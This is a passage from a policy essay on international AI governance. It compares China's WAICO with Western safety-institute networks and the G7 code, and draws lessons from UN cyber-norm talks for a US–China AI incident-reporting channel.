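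A new organisation does not obviously reduce fragmentation, and the UN dialogue already offers every country a seat. But WAICO adds training, technology and a permanent staff. These help a ministry with only three AI specialists, though they do not address the risk of runaway agents.

Critics see WAICO as a way for China to gain influence. Magliveras describes it as "a project devised and so far executed by one state, China", and suggests that its rules could become a basis for any future UN text. The Business Times column argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without having any authority. SESEC compares it with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

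For example, a government might send its officials to a course in Shanghai, run its first public services on a Chinese open-weight model and write its purchasing rules around the standards that came with it. Five years later, switching suppliers would mean retraining staff and rewriting software, even though nobody had ordered the government to choose China. The United States pursues similar aims through its own partnerships, so this criticism distinguishes WAICO less sharply than critics imply.

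Chinese influence would not necessarily be bad for safety. If Beijing required its developers to test frontier models for biological and cyber risks before publishing the weights, WAICO could spread that standard to dozens of countries that use those models, though it could also spread a weak one. The effect depends largely on China's domestic rules, which the United States might influence by exchanging test methods with Beijing.

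WAICO could become a base for narrow safety work without changing its founding agreement. The Council may set up working groups and subsidiary bodies, and it may admit states and international organisations as observers. A small technical group could agree on a form for reporting incidents, name a contact in each member government and invite outsiders to use the same form. But nobody appears to have proposed this at the Beijing meeting, where Iran asked for an ethics department. The foreign ministry's statement on ratification stressed practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. The first two readings are compatible and fit what WAICO has done so far, while the idea of using it for safety work is based only on what its rules would allow.

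### The small groups on the other side

The United States and its allies have involved fewer countries but done more technical work on frontier AI. In November 2024, nine countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) and the European Union met in San Francisco to start a network of AI safety institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", as the Trump administration had already done with the American institute.

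Members of the network run joint tests of AI models and compare their results. Testers have found, for instance, that small differences in how they set up a test can change a model's score. Two governments cannot agree on a threshold for danger if they measure it differently. China is not a member, so an exchange of test methods between Washington and Beijing would have to either give Chinese testers access to some of this work or repeat it.

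In October 2023 the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI, as part of its Hiroshima Process. Developers that follow the code test their models, protect the weights and share information about incidents, which is closer to the narrow commitments than anything in WAICO's agreement. Since 2025 companies have been able to publish reports through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on how they follow the code. Nobody checks whether the reports are true, and the code did not prevent OpenAI's long delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach.

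Western governments have also tried a treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to Magliveras, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it by August 2026 and none had ratified it. China's agreement probably moved faster because it requires less of its members and because China badly wanted it.

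Some countries have ties to both sides. Kenya belongs to both the network of institutes and WAICO. Zhaslan Madiyev, the Kazakh minister who signed WAICO's agreement in Shanghai, also went to Washington to join a partnership that favours "pro-innovation regulation", according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. Countries like these could bring a testing method or an incident form from one group to the other. They have a reason to do so, because using the same form for both groups would save a small ministry work.

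### When several bodies cover the same subject

Political scientists disagree about whether such overlap is beneficial. In a 2011 study of climate change, Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that a loose set of partly overlapping regimes can adapt better than one comprehensive regime, because willing states can proceed in one forum while others hold back, and failure in one forum does not end cooperation in the rest. Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026) takes a similar view of AI, based on an analysis of 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. It recommends cooperation in specific domains, where practical results can build support, without first reaching a comprehensive agreement on principles. However, policy documents are limited evidence of what these organisations' members do afterwards.

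Daniel Drezner argued in 2009 that overlap between international institutions mostly helps powerful states. They can take each issue to whichever forum suits them, or create a new one if none does. When several sets of rules apply, it is also harder to tell whether a state has broken a commitment or is following a different rule. Small states suffer most because they have too few diplomats and experts to follow every meeting.

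The UN's talks on cyber security are a test case because they split in two. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms of behaviour. One is that states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The next group failed to agree on a report in 2017, partly because its members disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations.

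In 2018 the General Assembly adopted two competing resolutions. An American resolution created another expert group, this time with 25 members, while a Russian one created a working group open to every UN member. Many diplomats expected the two groups to produce conflicting rules. Some governments without a place in the expert group welcomed the open one for the same reason governments now give for joining WAICO.

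Both groups reported by consensus in spring 2021 and endorsed the 2015 norms, so the rules did not get weaker. The open group had given many more governments a say in norms that a small number of experts had written. In 2024, a second open group launched a directory of contact points so that one government can reach the right official in another during a cyber incident. More than a hundred countries have joined the directory. The second group finished in July 2025, after agreeing on a single permanent forum to follow it.

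This is a better result than sceptics of overlapping bodies would have predicted, but it took almost seven years to get from two tracks back to one, and agreement on the norms did not reliably change behaviour. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an attack on the satellite company Viasat disconnected thousands of internet users across Europe and cut remote access to about 5,800 German wind turbines. Western governments blamed Russia, which had endorsed the norm on critical infrastructure less than a year earlier. Russia might reply that the norm applied only in peacetime, an argument that is easier to make when a promise is loosely worded.

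AI governance also lacks two things that helped the cyber talks converge. The United States, China and Russia all took part in both cyber groups, whereas the United States has stayed out of WAICO and China is outside the network of institutes. Both cyber groups could also rely on the 2015 norms. The nearest equivalent in AI is the declaration that the United States, China and 26 other countries signed with the European Union at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. It recognises that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but contains no comparable list of things that states should not do.

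Negotiations on cybercrime show a drawback of overlapping treaties. Western countries wanted others to join the Budapest Convention of 2001. Russia refused and sponsored a rival treaty at the UN, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. A government that disliked the older treaty's conditions could now choose the newer one. Human rights groups complained that the new treaty's powers to collect evidence had safeguards that were too weak.

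The harm from overlap seems to depend on what the bodies do. If two organisations both pass on warnings of AI accidents, the worst result is probably a duplicate message or confusion about which form to use. If both certify models as safe, developers will be tempted to go to the easier one, and buyers who do not know the difference will accept its certificate. Aviation avoids some of this because governments can refuse certificates that fall below ICAO's minimum standards, but AI has no such common minimum. Many overlapping bodies can therefore handle incident notification, but the main bodies need to agree on a standard before certifying models or limiting development.

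### What a universal body can add to a deal between two

The UN's scientific panel could supply facts and definitions that the United States and China might not accept from each other. The US–China channel still has no public definition of an AI incident, and either side may suspect a trap in the other's proposal. Both would find it easier to adopt a definition from the panel, whose 40 members include two Americans and two Chinese, although the American vote against the panel makes this harder for the present administration. The panel cannot prescribe policy, but it could describe levels of severity and let governments decide which level triggers a warning. It has no power to determine what happened in a particular accident, because that requires a company's logs.

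The UN could also act as a neutral host. The International Atomic Energy Agency already passes on notices of nuclear accidents between governments that may not talk to each other directly. An office in Geneva with a similar job for AI would need a few technical staff, secure communications and a list of contacts. It would not need authority over anyone's laboratories, so it should be possible to separate it from the centralised control that Kratsios rejected. WAICO's Secretariat would be a poor choice for passing messages between the rivals, because Washington is unlikely to send sensitive details about American AI agents to an organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

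Third countries would benefit more than the United States and China, which can call each other directly. With a directory like the one from the cyber talks, American officials would have known whom to contact in Canberra about the Medicare breach. But OpenAI would first have had to tell them about the breach, so the directory would have removed only the last part of the delay.

A third contribution would be to give other countries a way to join a deal the rivals have already made. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyber attacks to help its own companies. Two months later the leaders of the G20, which includes both countries and most other large economies, endorsed the same principle. Security firms reported fewer Chinese intrusions into American companies over the next year, though the decline had begun before the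 deal, and by 2018 the US government was accusing China of breaking it. The agreement spread much faster than a treaty would have because the two governments had already settled the wording, but G20 support did not make it last.

An AI incident agreement could spread the same way. The G20 would give it political weight, the General Assembly could open it to every country, and WAICO could help members with few technical staff set up a contact office. Each step depends on a text that other governments can read and copy. The United States and China could present one when the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, but so far they have published only their intention to set up a channel.
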